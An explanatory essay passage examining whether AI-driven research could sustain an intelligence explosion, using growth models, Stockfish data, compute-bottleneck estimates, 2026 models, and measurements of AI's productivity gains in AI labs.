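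### Whether the explosion needs the identity claim

Good's argument depends on whether better AI makes AI research more productive by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements, not on whether intelligence is the same as processing power.

A simple model shows this. Suppose that ability rises by one step with every tenfold increase in effective compute (the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software), which is the logarithmic relationship that critics often cite against an explosion. Suppose also that each step makes AI researchers m times as productive, and that the next step requires d times as much research as the last. Each step then takes d/m times as long as the one before. If the first step takes a year, the results are as follows:

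| Productivity gain per step (m) | Rise in difficulty per step (d) | Months for the first four steps | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Every step would be complete within 36 months |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady progress |
| 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

In the first row, the model predicts infinitely many steps in three years. Physical limits would prevent this, but the model could still describe a rapid acceleration before those limits applied. All three rows have the same logarithmic relationship between compute and ability, and differ only in the relative size of m and d.

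The claim that intelligence is the same as processing power would not be enough to show that an explosion would happen either. If it were true, a computer with twice the capacity would be twice as intelligent, but designing the next one might be three times as hard. Refuting the claim therefore removes one bad argument for an explosion, which forms part of Bostrom's case, but leaves Good's reasoning intact.

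The critics are right that Good had no basis for calling the explosion unquestionable. Neither Chalmers's comparison with Turing nor Bostrom's use of Moore's law shows that productivity gains would outweigh rising difficulty. Felten and Thorstad give good reasons to expect difficulty to rise, but don't show that it would rise faster than the productivity of AI researchers. The premise is therefore neither proven nor refuted, and settling it requires measurements of AI research itself.

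## Whether self-improvement pays for itself

Economists have long studied how far research productivity offsets rising difficulty in other kinds of innovation, and several have now applied their equations to AI.

### The growth condition

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a program gets out of each unit of computation. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, A doubles. Erdil and colleagues use a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

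growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which is the effect Thorstad emphasises. With β = 1, a doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth rate unless research input rises.
- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers at the same time. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
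- θ is a constant.

Now suppose that AI systems take over the research and run on a fixed number of computers. When they become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Progress therefore accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Apart from the effect of duplicated work, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of past research doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, but his threshold is also 1.)

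Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 0.7, β is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The first doubling then doubles the workforce but makes the next doubling 2^1.43, or 2.7, times as hard, so the next one takes 1.35 times as long, or about 16 months. If r is 1.3, β is 0.77. The next doubling is then only 1.7 times as hard, so the doubled workforce needs 0.85 times as long, or about 10 months.

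| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| All of the first ten | 53 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |

With r = 1.3, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 5.4 years. The model then predicts infinitely many doublings before the end of the seventh year, but physical limits would again prevent this.

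This model treats research as a quantity of labour, so enough copies of the same AI are as good as a more capable one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model comes close to equating intelligence with processing power, because running more copies takes only more computation.

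### What Stockfish's record suggests about r

To estimate r, researchers need records of both progress and effort, and Stockfish has unusually good ones. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. On the advice of a major contributor to the project, they counted about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network developers use to try out changes to the program.

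Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of 2.4 for r, but this shortcut works only once progress has settled at a pace that the growth in research can sustain. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the whole equation, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps like the one the neural network caused in 2020. They estimated λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which makes r about 0.82. At these values, increased testing raised the growth rate by about 9% a year (0.392 × 23%), while rising difficulty lowered it by about 26% (0.476 × 55%). The shortcut overestimated the return on research because Stockfish was improving faster than its testing could sustain.

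The standard error of r is 0.15, so its 95% range is about 0.5 to 1.1, which spans the threshold. Even at the central estimate, if Stockfish could do its own research, its progress would slow only gently, with each doubling of its efficiency taking about 6% longer than the one before.

The estimate also depends on how many Elo points a doubling of efficiency adds. In the timing experiments, doubling Stockfish's speed added between 21 and 130 points, depending on the conditions. If a doubling adds 73 points rather than 99, the same gains in strength represent more doublings of efficiency, and r rises from 0.82 to about 1.1 (0.82 × 99/73). So the chess record isn't enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

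Erdil and colleagues also made rougher estimates for other software, including SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
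| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four estimates are above 1, but each relies on a single figure for progress over the whole period. The research input is the number of people who published on the subject, many of whom may have contributed nothing to the best programs. Only the estimate for SAT solvers has an interval entirely above 1, and the doubling time it uses is little more than a guess. That doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

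Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for productivity in the whole American economy. However, research input and productivity both rose so steadily that it is hard to tell from the data how one affected the other. Thompson and colleagues' chess regression had the same problem, because it also related two quantities that rise together.

### What a game can show about AI research

Stockfish is good evidence that software improvements become harder to find, because its developers have pursued the same goal for more than a decade and can measure a change in strength precisely by playing more games. AI researchers have no such stable target, and testing one idea may use a large part of a data centre.

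The chess data have a weakness too. More testing may lead to improvements, but developers may also run more tests when they expect improvements. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and found none.

The limitation of Felten's argument from chess also applies here. Stockfish's history can help us estimate how fast difficulty rises, but not how much research a better AI system would contribute.

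### When ideas have to wait for computers

The growth condition treated AI systems as the only input to research, but in practice they also need computers for experiments. If each idea requires a long training run, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use a few thousand machines.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a formula from economics. If K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both are equally important at the start, then

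research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The table shows how research effort changes when labour increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
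| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. A software-only explosion, in which the stock of computers stays fixed, would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without growing in number. When σ is above 1, an explosion again requires r to exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's share of research. If that share is half, an r of 1.3 has the same effect as 0.65, and progress slows down.

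To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this basis, they estimate that σ is 2.58, which would leave a software-only explosion possible.

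They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the company's best models. This reversed the result, and the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the amount of compute the best models need grew faster than the price of compute fell. Suppose the price falls to a tenth while the best models need a thousand times as much compute. An experiment at full scale then costs a hundred times more. The companies did not rely much more on researchers as these experiments became more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't easily replace experiments.

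Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in their second calculation. An error of the same factor throughout would not distort either estimate, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong.

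Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may use different definitions of training, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about this split, which is the quantity that matters most here.

Better researchers could get around part of the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-scale result, the same computers can test a thousand times as many ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale suggests that some of the most valuable improvements hardly show up in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available for training. AI researchers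 could then keep finding better methods but couldn't produce better models until new hardware arrived.

A software-only intelligence explosion becomes harder the more AI research depends on processing power. Critics often claim almost the opposite, that the explosion only makes sense if intelligence is processing power.

### Four models from 2026

Researchers published several more detailed models in 2026, including those by Tadepalli, Ord, Cunningham and colleagues, and Burtsev (2026) in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

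| Model | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | A gain in efficiency must lead, through better AI and more research, to a further gain at least as large | Probably not met so far, but the effect is getting stronger |
| Ord | For infinite growth in a finite time, rounds of improvement must become shorter and shorter, approaching zero quickly enough | Infinite growth is hard to achieve, but growth faster than exponential is not |
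| Burtsev | The research gain that reaches the next system must exceed the rise in difficulty | No forecast; fast progress alone does not show that the condition holds |
| Tadepalli | AI's share of research tasks and its efficiency at those tasks must both grow fast enough | Met in 49% of simulations |

Ord notes that AI improves in rounds, since somebody has to build and train each new system. Suppose every round makes AI 50% more capable. The first takes six months, and each one after that is 10% shorter. Infinitely many rounds would then take only five years in total, so capability would become infinite by the end of them. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after about four years, and growth becomes exponential. From then on, AI becomes 50% more capable every month, or about 130 times as capable every year.

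Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth, because the returns may change later. A measured value of the returns parameter r is therefore evidence about the period it comes from, and extrapolating it over ten or twenty doublings is a guess.

Burtsev compares the gain from better AI with how much harder further progress becomes, as epidemiologists compare new infections with old ones. Suppose a small advance in AI could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of this gain remains after testing, review and training the next system. If the same advance makes further progress 2.5% harder, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 3/2.5, or 1.2, and improvements amplify one another. If only a third of the gain remains, the ratio is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the effect of the improvements dies away.

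In Burtsev's basic model, adding computers or staff speeds up a company's progress without changing this ratio, so processing power affects how fast self-improvement goes but not whether it sustains itself. A ratio above 1 may not last, because difficulty may rise until it outweighs the gains. Several companies can also exceed 1 together when none does alone. If two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, the combined ratio is 1.1. These numbers are illustrative, and Burtsev does not estimate the real values.

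Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the simpler models combine. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or more efficient at the tasks it already does. Either kind alone has a limited effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to run the equivalent of 100 more. If AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the company's research rises by at most 10%. If AI's efficiency instead grows without limit but people still have to do half of the tasks, research levels off at about six times what the people could do alone. That figure depends on the value Tadepalli chose for how far one task can substitute for another.

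Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model completes it in half of its attempts, and it has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this with data on how long different tasks take people, and estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

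The 49% in the table comes from drawing values at random from these ranges, so it mainly reflects how close the efficiency estimate is to 1. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

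All these calculations concern software. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computers. This loop could continue even if a software-only loop stalls.

### How much a better model would have to help

Cunningham and colleagues also try to check their condition against recent data. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points. Efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that the next tripling of efficiency will require three times as much research. For self-improvement to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must therefore triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

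They estimate that the actual effect is 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey reported with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, seven points raise research effort only 1.9-fold, short of the threefold increase needed.

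The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return on research by dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that overstated r for Stockfish by a factor of three. If it overstates r as much for AI, the threshold is about 46% per point. But if software efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold is about 9%, the same as the measured effect. With the tenfold growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite from another estimate, the threshold is 7%, and the condition already holds.

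The 9% could also be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and even a correct figure would cover only the work people do, while research also needs compute. However, the 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent gain could be higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

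### Conflicting measurements and private data

The available measurements of AI's contribution to research differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues report the following figures.

| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | People judge their own productivity |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, 2026 | About 4 times as productive | People judge their own productivity, and their company sells the tool |
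| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | More code need not mean more progress |
| Research decisions by Claude and by human researchers | Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | Covers one part of research |

An eightfold increase in code could come with a much smaller increase in research, since engineers may write longer programs or attempt less valuable projects when code is easier to produce. The survey results are also hard to interpret because a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the study is weak evidence of their current effect, but it is a reason to prefer measured results to impressions.

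OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the company finds the models valuable. But without the starting share, we can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different effects on research.

AI systems working alone also get mixed results in tests. Developers report that their recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. Optimisation is easy to check automatically, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in such areas. If the acceleration stayed in those areas, AI might become much cheaper to train and run without improving as quickly at work whose quality is hard to judge.

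In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. If he is right but r is below 1, progress would still slow down even with AI systems doing all the research, unless companies kept adding computers.

AI companies keep the most useful numbers private. Outsiders have almost no data on how much compute the companies use to run AI systems for research, and little on the training compute of models released since 2024. Published staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling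 the researchers would help nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of computers is unlikely to hold AI research back soon.
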